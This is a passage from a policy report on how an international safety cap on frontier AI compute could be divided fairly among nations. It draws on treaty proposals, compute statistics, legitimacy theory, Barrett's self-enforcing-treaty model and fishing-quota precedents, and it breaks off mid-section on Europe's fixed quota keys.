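# Dividing Scarce Frontier Compute Fairly Among Nations Under a Safety Cap

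## What a safety cap on compute would ration

A safety cap on compute is an international limit on the computing power anyone may use to build the most capable AI systems, meant to reduce the danger from those systems. Several research groups have drafted such limits in recent years, but as of December 2026 no government has accepted one.

Most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, with China a distant second and all other countries sharing the rest. Any safety cap on compute would therefore need some rule for who may use the compute it allows. States have faced the same question over fish, carbon emissions, vaccines and radio frequencies, and have tried dividing them by past use, population, need and order of arrival, among other principles. With compute, what there is to divide depends a good deal on how the cap works.

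### Why the proposals count chips and operations

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. In training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, as it processes an enormous amount of data. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses. Using the finished model is called inference, and each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. Many developers also train a finished model further to adapt or improve it, which is called post-training.

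FLOP counts the total operations in a computation, while FLOP per second measures how fast a chip performs them. Speed is usually measured against Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. Proposals convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

A safety cap limits FLOP, the number of floating-point operations used in training, as a proxy for the abilities people worry about. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit those abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training a system. By contrast, a developer can estimate the amount of computation in advance, and an inspector can check it.

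It also helps that very few firms can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify AI agreements, lists the bottlenecks: the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only three companies produce the fast memory used with the chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could track each new chip from the factory to the building that houses it.

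Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named owning company, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a facility of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and a facility of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. A count of the world's chips would therefore be good for large facilities and poor for small ones, and a cap that depended on finding every small cluster would be unreliable.

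### Three kinds of cap, and what each makes scarce

A per-run ceiling forbids any single training run above a set number of FLOP. It makes permission scarce, because some runs below the ceiling will need approval, developers will seek exceptions for some runs above it (to train a medical model, say), and someone has to grant or refuse the permits. The ceiling does not itself divide compute among countries, since all of them face the same limit and one country's run does not reduce what the next is allowed.

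A compute budget limits the total that all parties together may hold or use. Any chip allotted to one country is unavailable to the others, so the parties have to divide the total among themselves. Chips are already scarce. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of compute and says rising prices risk shutting out researchers and scientists. Chips are now rationed by price, and a budget would either add a political allocation or replace price with one.

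A limit on chips outside monitored sites lets a country own many chips, as long as it keeps all but small clusters at sites inspectors can monitor. Inspectors can monitor only a limited number of sites, so the right to host one is valuable.

Any safety cap on compute needs a body to set it and later change it. Votes on that body may be the scarcest thing the cap would ration, because an organisation whose 190 members each held a veto would rarely decide anything.

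### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft treaty, the main worked example of a cap, uses all three devices.

The treaty prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that predate it. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its training code and data before it starts, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, either of whom may refuse. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. The treaty's technical body may also authorise exceptions for activities it deems safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even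 above the ban's limits.

The rule on sites covers any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every such cluster must be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Private owners keep their chips, but the technical body can tell a country to consolidate them into fewer sites. Chips must stay switched off where the body cannot verify what they are doing.

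The 16-chip figure comes from a calculation by Scher and colleagues, who assume low-precision operations and 50 per cent utilisation. They find that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore reach the monitored band but would struggle to reach the prohibited one.

The treaty's Executive Council may, but need not, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to keep any party from stockpiling enough to race ahead after quitting. Scher and colleagues intend such a limit to allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications". They do not specify how to share the new chips among countries. If replacement comes first, though, most of them would go to whoever has the old ones, which in effect divides them by past use.

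The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It takes its own initiatives only by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. It appoints that body's director, sets the budget, and chooses which other countries may sit in on its discussions. It must also agree unanimously before anyone sells chip-making equipment, even to another party to the agreement. Council members fund the regime. The draft leaves room for more members, and Scher and colleagues expect states with significant power or leverage over AI may join. They defend the small start on grounds of speed and "underlying geopolitical realities", which fairly reflects the concentration of chips in the two countries. However, countries outside the Council would have no power to change the compute limits that apply to them.

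### How far apart the proposals are

The level of the cap is far from settled. Koopmanschap and Barten checked eight proposals for thresholds and found that only four give any. The four are the MIRI draft and 2025 proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on speed above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring above this speed |
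|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The strictest ban sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP and the loosest at 10^27, and this thousandfold gap matters for distribution as well as safety. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their 16 chips, a country with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^27 in about thirty-two years. A country with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^27 in about four months. Under the lower ceiling, a country with a modest cluster can therefore do any training run that the richest country may lawfully do. Under the higher one, the cap constrains only the few countries with enough chips to reach it, and the rest are still limited by their own hardware.

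Speed limits cap the rate of computation rather than the total. A limit of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s, and a developer running continuously at that rate would need about three years to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit would usually constrain developers before the ceiling did.

The most detailed recent plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then advance slowly together. The plan does not centre on a permanent ceiling on compute, though it envisages "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. It most directly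 spreads knowledge, which would matter a great deal to a country with engineers and some chips, but much less to one with no chips to run the published methods on.

### Where the compute is

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips and models, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is in the rest of the world. An earlier study of the largest installations, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found 75 per cent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

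The distribution of compute by owner differs from its distribution by location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese owners account for 1.12 million of the 20.2 million chips in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, a little over 5 per cent. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave out chips smuggled past American export controls (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*). Epoch AI's median guess for smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps a third of China's total compute. China's share is thus about 5 or about 10 per cent depending on the method, and that choice could double its allowance under a budget based on existing holdings.

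The total also grows fast. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that the whole stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* cover only new sales. They show that the compute chipmakers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. A budget frozen at today's total would seem generous for a few months but severe after two years. A growing budget would need a rule for the growth, which would soon far exceed the original stock. At 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in one year have more computing power than all those sold before, so an excluded country could gain more from a good share of new chips than from any claim on old ones.

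Two countries with equal allowances in FLOP per second could also have quite unequal ability to use AI if one had newer chips. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips are better at moving data as well as at arithmetic.

A per-run ceiling would not restrict most of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI.

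### A uniform ceiling is not neutral

Applying the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP to everyone is equal treatment in one respect, because it stops the leaders from pulling further ahead by training bigger models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their own plan.

The cap would leave untouched everything the leaders did before it began. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, their owners may keep them, sell access to them and train them further, up to 10^23 FLOP. A country that had built none could never build an equal model the same way. Many frontier models have come out since mid-2025, so a ceiling at the same height would protect a larger head start today than when it was drafted. The leaders would also keep an advantage in hardware, because the draft lets existing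 data centres go on serving existing models, and in chip-making, because any newcomer needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing to buy the equipment.

Open release softens this disadvantage for latecomers. Anyone can download the weights of models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), and no treaty could practically recall them. A latecomer would therefore start from whatever models the leaders had released, on whatever chips it could get. This equality seems real but rather precarious, since it depends on the leaders' choices, and they mostly do not release their best models.

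### One dangerous run or the sum of all runs

How countries divide a compute cap could affect safety, so emissions budgets, the obvious model, are an imperfect guide. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it, so negotiators can divide a carbon budget however they like without changing the climate. The compute proposals are meant to prevent a different kind of harm. Scher and colleagues argue that any actor who built superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right, one sufficiently large run could do all the harm, and the risk depends on how the total is divided.

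Dividing a compute budget among more nations can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose a dangerous run takes D FLOP, and the parties split a yearly budget of B FLOP into n equal shares. If B/n is smaller than D, no holder can complete the dangerous run alone in a year, and finer division makes everyone safer, provided that holders cannot pool or sell their shares. If B/n is larger than D, each extra holder is another party that could cause the disaster. If each has an independent chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent, this is about 2 per cent for two holders and 18 per cent for twenty. Real holders would not be independent, and some would be more careful than others, but the risk would still tend to rise with the number of holders.

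D also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. A share set at a tenth of the dangerous amount would therefore become dangerous after about two years. This is why their draft restricts research as well as training, and why Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to grow more expensive as smaller, more widely owned facilities become sufficient for breaking the rules.

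Kokotajlo and colleagues weigh the same facts differently. They fear that whoever wins a secret race would control the world's only superintelligent systems. This danger comes from having too few holders, and they want several companies in several countries to advance in full view of one another. They disagree with MIRI largely about whether openness and verification can keep p small for each participant. If they can, adding holders reduces safety only slightly and helps protect against domination.

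Total compute also matters to some extent. If a model can do serious harm merely by running, or can automate AI research, then the number of chips running it matters, and Scher and colleagues accept that controls would have to cover inference as well as training. A cap for that situation would be much more like a carbon budget.

### Who counts as excluded

A frontier state is a country whose companies build the most capable AI systems, at present chiefly the United States and China. In this report, an excluded country is one that holds little frontier compute when a cap begins and has no decisive say over the cap's terms. China's share of compute is small compared with America's, but it has a veto under the MIRI draft, so it is not excluded.

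The definition covers every country except the United States and China, rich or poor. These countries share about 18 per cent of recent compute. They include wealthy states with strong universities and states with no AI industry, which would want different things from a cap. They also include countries where AI is already in use. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, while the United States and China largely control the infrastructure.

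The hard cases are countries that matter to the supply chain but hold little compute. The Netherlands has ASML. Taiwan has TSMC, and Scher and colleagues would include Taiwan through a side arrangement, since it could not easily sign. Whether such places count as excluded depends on whether they can turn their position into a vote, and Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, give reasons for caution. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one position is on Swiss territory. Companies headquartered in Vietnam have one position, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. They note that neither kind of connection establishes government control. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre may bear the electricity costs and have inspectors on site, yet have no right to decide how the chips are used.

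## Fairness, legitimacy and the ways a country can defect

A country with no vote on a compute cap may object that its share is too small or that it wasn't consulted. Even if it has no objection, it may still benefit from breaking the cap. These three problems need separate names because a larger share won't satisfy a government that wanted a vote, and a vote won't remove the incentive to cheat.

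A fair share is the amount a country would get under a defensible principle of division, such as dividing by population or need. These principles conflict, so a share can be fair under one and unfair under another. A procedure is fair if everyone bound by the decision gets a hearing and the same rules apply to all of them.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule. People subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to comply that does not depend on the merits of each rule, just as a club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow one she thinks is silly. The public can be wrong about whether an institution has this right.

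Hurd, in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguishes three reasons for complying with a rule: self-interest, where compliance brings a benefit; fear of punishment; and the belief that one ought to obey. He admits that nobody can observe a government's motives directly, but he expects each to leave different evidence. A regime that rests on fear spends heavily on surveillance and gets little compliance when the enforcer is not looking. Fear is therefore a poor basis for a compute cap, since an undeclared cluster of 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Relying on self-interest costs less, but it works only as long as the incentives last.

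### How the four come apart

A division of compute can be fair even if the countries that set it had no right to do so. If the United States and China divided a compute budget among all countries by population without consulting anyone else, India and Nigeria would get far more than they hold now, and an egalitarian would find little to object to in the shares. But the two powers could replace the formula the following year, and a government that had welcomed the first formula would have no reason to obey the second except fear or advantage.

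Suppose a small state accepts a tenth of the compute it would get if shares were set by population. Its negotiators had a full hearing, its parliament voted, and it preferred cheap access to foreign AI systems to chips it could not use. The split is unfair by population, but the state agreed to it and has a reason to keep its word. How much that agreement counts depends largely on whether the state could have refused. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a weak democracy hardly joins the World Trade Organization (WTO) voluntarily when staying out would cost it so much.

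Even when an agreement gives every country equal duties and benefits, each can gain by quitting while the others comply. A study by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) describes ten identical countries that share a pollutant. If all ten cut emissions by the same large amount, each gets a net benefit of 20,000 units. If one quits while the other nine continue their cuts, it gets 32,600.

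### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

The standard that Buchanan and Keohane propose for global institutions rests on an argument with roughly these steps:

1. States need institutions to obtain some goods that none of them can obtain alone.
2. An institution can supply those goods only if states treat its rules as binding without reopening each one.
3. People disagree deeply about justice, so they would never unite behind an institution if each insisted that it be fully just. Progress towards justice also needs working institutions, so holding out for perfection defeats itself.
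4. The test for support should therefore be weaker than justice, but it should still appeal to moral reasons that people with different views share.

Buchanan and Keohane's "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" proposes three conditions for legitimacy. The first is minimal moral acceptability, which means that the institution must not persist in serious injustice, chiefly violations of the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, freedom from slavery and subsistence. The second is comparative benefit, under which an institution loses its claim to support if a feasible alternative would do significantly more good without excessive transition costs. The third is institutional integrity, which rules out a gross mismatch between what an institution professes and what it does. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy food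 under sanctions. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's circle.

These conditions are presumptions, and an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of them it meets and the more fully it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane add that the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights is presumptively necessary. Because outsiders can rarely check the conditions themselves, the institution must explain its policies publicly and let outsiders challenge its goals and the terms on which it is held accountable.

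A compute cap could do well on comparative benefit if it lowered the risk of catastrophe. The integrity standard would be harder to meet. If the cap's sponsors approved exceptions for their own companies but refused similar requests from abroad, they would repeat what Buchanan and Keohane criticise in the International Monetary Fund, which relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons. Openness would also be difficult, because inspectors who read a developer's training code could not publish it without spreading the methods the cap is meant to contain.

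An excluded country could object that all three conditions are compatible with domination, since rich states could write the rules and take most of the gains without violating anyone's basic rights. Buchanan and Keohane raise this objection themselves and reply that people disagree about what fairness between states requires, so a standard that fixed the answer in advance would lose the support it needs. Their standard instead provides for revision by requiring the institution to give outsiders the information and opportunity to argue for fairer terms, and to respond when they do.

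The reply works only to the extent that outsiders can apply pressure. It suits trade or the environment, where independent groups publish criticism and legislatures can act on it. But a well-informed critic in Nairobi could not outvote the two-member council in the MIRI draft treaty and would have few other ways to influence it.

Buchanan and Keohane also reject a simpler safeguard, that an institution is legitimate only if every state consents to it. They think this would give tyrannies a veto. They also think that weak states, which are the majority in most multilateral bodies, have less to fear from powerful states acting inside an institution than outside it. This second point is a strong argument for weak states to join a body like the WTO, but a weaker one for them to accept a body in which they have no seats.

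### Why states obey rules that nobody enforces

Franck (1988), in *Legitimacy in the International System*, begins by asking why most states follow international rules much of the time, although hardly anyone can force them to. He answers that rules themselves exert a pull towards compliance, which grows when states believe that a rule was made and is applied through what he calls right process. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, he measures a rule's legitimacy by four indicators.

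A rule is determinate when it is clear what it requires. A 1958 convention let a coastal state's continental shelf extend as far as technology allowed anyone to exploit the seabed, which in effect set no limit. A 1982 convention replaced this rule with limits based on distance and depth. Franck's best evidence that clear terms matter comes from the 1980s, when Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice for, among other things, mining its harbours. The United States had reserved the right to withhold from the court any dispute that it classed as domestic. Its lawyers never invoked this reservation, apparently because no one could credibly call mining a foreign harbour a domestic matter. They lost on every other ground. The United States then refused to accept the judgment, so the clear term seems to have constrained its lawyers' arguments more than the government's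 conduct.

By this measure, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is an excellent rule, but an exception for whatever activities a technical body deems safe is a poor one, because every government will interpret it in its own favour.

Coherence means treating like cases alike and making exceptions only on principles found elsewhere in the law. Franck imagines a plan that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with A to M. Nobody would accept it, even though it would help many poor countries. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, banned favouritism between trading partners but later let rich countries favour the poorest, an exception states could reconcile with the treaty's purpose of expanding trade for everyone. There are many such precedents for a compute cap that gives the least developed countries easier terms, but giving two countries a permanent veto would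 need a better justification than that they own the most chips.

The remaining indicators are symbolic validation and adherence. Symbolic validation is the use of symbols to signal authority. The blue helmets of UN peacekeepers, for example, often restrain armies that could easily overrun them. Adherence is a rule's connection to the higher rules for making rules, such as that states are equal, that only their consent can restrict their sovereignty, and that their consent binds them.

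For Franck, fairness consists of legitimacy and distributive justice. The two can conflict, since legitimacy favours settled order and justice often requires change. A cap that froze countries' shares at first-year levels could be clear and properly ratified, yet grow more unjust each year as excluded countries developed industries that needed chips.

### Consent, voice and results

Governments use "legitimate" to mean at least three different things: that a state consented to the regime, that it has a voice in making and changing the rules, or that the regime delivers good results for that state and for others. A cap could meet any one of these standards without meeting the other two.

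A country that joins late and signs a finished text consents to rules it had no say in writing. A say in the rules is also what excluded countries have most clearly lacked so far. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites UN figures on seven recent AI governance initiatives. Only 7 of the 193 UN members took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none. This has begun to change, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counts India's turn as host of the global AI summit and the initiatives of Brazil and South Africa in the G20 as hopeful signs, though attending a summit gives a country much less influence than voting on a compute limit.

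How much voice each country should have is a separate dispute. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) examines the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that equal votes are wrong where stakes are unequal. On that view, a system of voluntary treaties has an advantage over a world parliament because a state with a great deal to lose can decline to join. For a compute cap, the argument's implications depend on which stakes count. People in Bolivia have as much to lose from extinction as people in California, which favours equal votes, but places with AI companies have far more to lose from slower AI development, which favours giving them more say.

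### Does a risk of extinction lower the standard?

Advocates of a quick deal between the strongest powers could answer these objections by saying that the situation is an emergency. The fullest philosophical defence of that kind of answer concerns climate change. Mittiga's (2021) *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* splits legitimacy into two levels. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to keep its people safe. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways its people can accept, which at present usually means democracy and individual rights. A government can meet both requirements in ordinary times, but they may conflict in a grave emergency. Mittiga argues that safety then comes first, because a government that cannot protect its people has no legitimacy. He cites wartime powers and the COVID-19 restrictions as cases most people already accept. He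 offers the argument as a warning that anyone who dislikes authoritarian power should prevent the crises that would justify it.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution that fails one or two of their conditions may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if the institution is able and willing to correct the fault.

Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, reports that the critics Nomi Lazar and Jeremy Wallace reject authoritarian powers over climate change outright, partly because they regard emergency powers as inherently dangerous. ZNetwork's *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* argues instead that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. Mittiga's own later proposal relies on activism and citizens' climate assemblies, and Mittiga accepts that it may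 need both more democratic and more authoritarian elements.

The emergency argument is somewhat weaker for a compute cap than for a government. Mittiga applies it to a government and the citizens it protects, but a council of two powers would be protecting foreigners who cannot remove it and whose governments may doubt that the emergency exists. Mittiga finds a similar problem in Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who based legitimacy entirely on safety but left it unclear who decides whether the sovereign is keeping people safe. More importantly, an emergency can justify a limit on compute without justifying any particular division of the compute allowed under it. If 10^24 FLOP is the safe ceiling, it is equally safe whether or not Brazil has a vote, unless Brazil's vote would delay the ceiling or raise it.

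Delay is a serious concern and part of Scher and colleagues' case for starting with two members. Whether such a small council could claim an emergency licence then depends mostly on Buchanan and Keohane's third requirement. The claim would be plausible if the treaty fixed a date for admitting other members, and much less plausible if the founders could postpone admission indefinitely.

### Four forms of defection

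A government dissatisfied with a cap, or merely tempted, can defect in four ways.

A country can stay out of the agreement. Barrett (1998) stresses in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that states have no general duty to join treaties. Many benefits of a safety cap would also reach outsiders. If the cap kept everyone from building a superintelligence, a country that never signed would be as safe from one as a country that had given up its own data centres.

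A country can remain a member and cheat by running undeclared chips or disguising a large training run as several small ones. Cheating depends on secrecy, so it suits small operations better than large ones, and it becomes more attractive as better methods reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system.

A country can defect by leaving the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms and environmental treaties and found that most have rules for a single state's withdrawal, but none sets conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that is silent about withdrawal generally does not permit it, though a state may still appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Such changes are hard to foresee, but Finke suggests that one likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance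 of building more advanced AI than the members. A country that left and gained such a chance could therefore give others a legal ground to leave. He recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, which is shorter than most treaties require and roughly how long the fastest data-centre build so far took. A withdrawal can be disputed even when the treaty has a clear clause. The United Nations, for example, does not recognise North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

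A country can also build a rival bloc, pooling chips, engineers and money with other dissatisfied countries under their own rules. This is the hardest form of defection to organise, because excluded countries have so little compute between them and foreign companies control some of it. It could also do the most damage, because a bloc can reach a scale that none of its members could reach alone, and it gives any country thinking of leaving an alternative to join. The bloc's founders might claim, with some justice, to be replacing an illegitimate institution with a better one.

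### When a treaty enforces itself

No world government can punish a state for any of this, so a durable cap has to be one that states want to keep. The economist Scott Barrett turned that idea into a test. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, models treaties that no third party can enforce. Let k be the number of members, V_in(k) the net benefit to each member when there are k of them, and V_out(k) the net benefit to each outsider. The treaty is stable when two conditions hold:

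- No member gains by leaving: V_in(k) ≥ V_out(k − 1).
- No outsider gains by joining: V_out(k) ≥ V_in(k + 1).

The arguments change because leaving reduces the membership by one and joining raises it by one. In the FAO's pollution example, country i cuts its emissions by q_i and receives ωQ − cq_i²/2, where Q is everyone's total cut, ω is each country's benefit per unit cut and c sets the cost. An outsider counts only its own benefit and cuts by ω/c. Each member counts the benefit to all k members and cuts by ωk/c. Substituting these amounts reduces the first condition to (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, so leaving does not pay with three members or fewer. The second condition, that joining does not pay, holds once there are two members. The stable treaty therefore has two or three members, however many countries share the pollutant.

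With ten countries, ω = 10 and c = 0.25, each member of a three-country treaty gets 4,600. It would get the same if it left, so it has no incentive to leave. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but 6,200 by staying out. The three-country treaty raises the total benefit for all ten countries from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

Other assumptions give anything from no members to all of them. But Barrett (1998) finds that nearly 200 countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains from it are small. The more a treaty would achieve, the more each country gains by leaving others to uphold it, and the less willing the others are to punish that country by abandoning the treaty, because doing so would hurt them too.

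Barrett also takes up a dispute about why states keep their treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states follow a norm of compliance, so sanctions matter little. George Downs and his co-authors answered that compliance looks good because states sign treaties that require little of them. Barrett assumes that the norm works perfectly and finds that this hardly changes the number of members, because states can still decline to join. If he is right, the kind of legitimacy Franck describes will do more to prevent cheating than to increase membership.

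Changing the payoffs does more to keep countries in. If members impose a penalty s on outsiders, the first condition becomes V_in(k) ≥ V_out(k − 1) − s, and in the example a penalty of 12,600 would keep all ten in. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances restricts trade with non-members and has nearly universal membership. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such restrictions. For compute, the natural penalty or reward is access to advanced chips, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) makes the main incentive for joining. A few firms control the supply of these chips, so members could withhold them, though they would lose sales and might drive the countries they refuse towards a rival supplier.

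If one large run could endanger everyone, a country able to carry it out might end the protection for all, itself included, by leaving. Unlike with pollution, this could help the cap hold. For that country, V_out(k − 1) would be little better than having no cap, so a government that believed in the danger would stay. A country with 1,000 chips could leave without noticeably weakening the cap, so it would be the most tempted to leave, until better methods made 1,000 chips enough to matter.

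Barrett's model assumes that each outsider acts alone. If outsiders can form a rival bloc and pool their chips, V_out rises with each country that joins them, and a cap that was stable against single departures may fail when several countries leave together. The payoffs also leave out resentment, though people in bargaining experiments often give up money rather than accept an insulting split. Generous shares can counter both problems only up to a point, because under a fixed compute budget, raising one country's V_in lowers another's, and that other country may be the next to consider leaving.

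## Shares based on past use: fishing quotas

Under past-use shares, also known as grandfathering, each party gets the same fraction of the compute budget as it had of all use during an earlier reference period. If the United States had 72 per cent of the world's AI compute in the reference year, it would get 72 per cent of the budget. This gives the governments that already hold the most compute a reason to stay in the agreement, which matters because they could do the most damage by leaving.

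The Kyoto Protocol set its emissions targets relative to past use, mostly 1990 emissions, but fishing quotas have a longer record and more instructive failures.

### Why negotiators reach for past use

Governments favor shares based on past use even when no other country is pressing for them. According to The Skipper's *How Europe divides up its fish*, 21 of the 22 coastal states in the European Union count catch history when dividing their national quota among their own boats. They do so because it protects existing livelihoods, the records already exist, the law has long worked this way, and owners can invest with some confidence.

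The argument about livelihoods rests on settled expectations. A skipper who borrowed money for a boat when anyone could fish made a reasonable plan, and a rule that halved his catch overnight would ruin him through no fault of his own. A company that signed a long electricity contract for a data centre could make much the same argument. This is a good reason to change shares gradually but a poor reason never to change them, because the skipper eventually pays off the loan and scraps the boat, while a fixed share lasts until someone amends it. Chips go out of date much faster than trawlers, so they justify a shorter grace period.

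One argument for basing shares on past use is that it makes agreement easier, because people can dispute need or responsibility endlessly, whereas catches are recorded in logbooks. Past-use shares also leave the biggest users with the same fraction as before, which in Barrett's terms makes membership more attractive to the countries whose departure would hurt most. But this second argument is about bargaining power and does little to show that the shares are fair.

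### Whether first use creates a right

Some defenders go further and argue that early users have earned their shares. Their argument comes from John Locke, who wrote in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that a person who mixes labour with something unowned comes to own it, provided there is "enough, and as good" left for others. On this view, nobody owned the fish, or the right to do large computations, before the cap. The early users put in labour and money and took nothing that others needed, so they have a right to carry on, and a cap should cut everyone's use in the same proportion.

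Locke holds that a fish caught at sea belongs to whoever catches it. But he calls the ocean "that great and still remaining common of mankind", so the labour of fishing this year gives no title to next year's catch. Farmland is different because the farmer who clears a field makes it more productive, while a fishing fleet leaves fewer fish in the sea.

Locke's condition also stops holding once fish are scarce enough to need a cap. While fish are plentiful, a large catch leaves enough for everyone, but under scarcity every extra tonne leaves less for somebody else. A defender can reply that rights acquired in times of plenty survive, just as a farmer keeps a field after the country fills up. But the farmer already owned the field, so the reply works for fish only if early fishers already owned a percentage of the fish in the sea.

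Early users who did not know they were doing harm have a good defence against blame, and perhaps against having to pay for past damage, but their ignorance does not give them a right to continue. If a factory had spent years dumping a chemical that everyone thought harmless, a regulator might reasonably decline to fine it, but would hardly license it to dump more than its competitors because it started earlier.

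For AI, the period of innocence was also short. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than 5 per cent of today's stock of compute existed when they signed.

Locke's argument does support ownership of existing chips, because people designed, made and bought them. A treaty that seized them would be taking property. A share of a future compute budget is different, since it is mostly permission to use chips that nobody has made yet.

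### How a quota is set and split

Fishing quotas start with biologists' estimates of the stock. In the north-east Atlantic, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) estimates the weight of fish old enough to spawn and compares it with a critical limit, below which the stock reproduces poorly. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) put the spawning stock at about 2.7 million tonnes against a limit of about 3.1 million. ICES therefore advised a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes in 2026, which would give the stock an even chance of being above the limit in 2027.

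Governments then set the total allowable catch, which may differ from the advice, and split it into national quotas. Each EU country divides its quota among its own fleet and must make sure the fleet does not exceed it, according to the Council of the EU's *How fishing catch limits and quotas are set*. In 2025 the total for North Sea sole was 9,995 tonnes and the Dutch share was 65.25 per cent, so Dutch boats could land 6,521 tonnes.

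### Europe's fixed keys

Under the EU's system, called relative stability, each member gets the same percentage of a given stock every year, whatever the total. These percentages, known as keys, date from 1983. Sobrino and Sobrido (2017), in *The Common Fisheries Policy*, describe how officials arrived at them.

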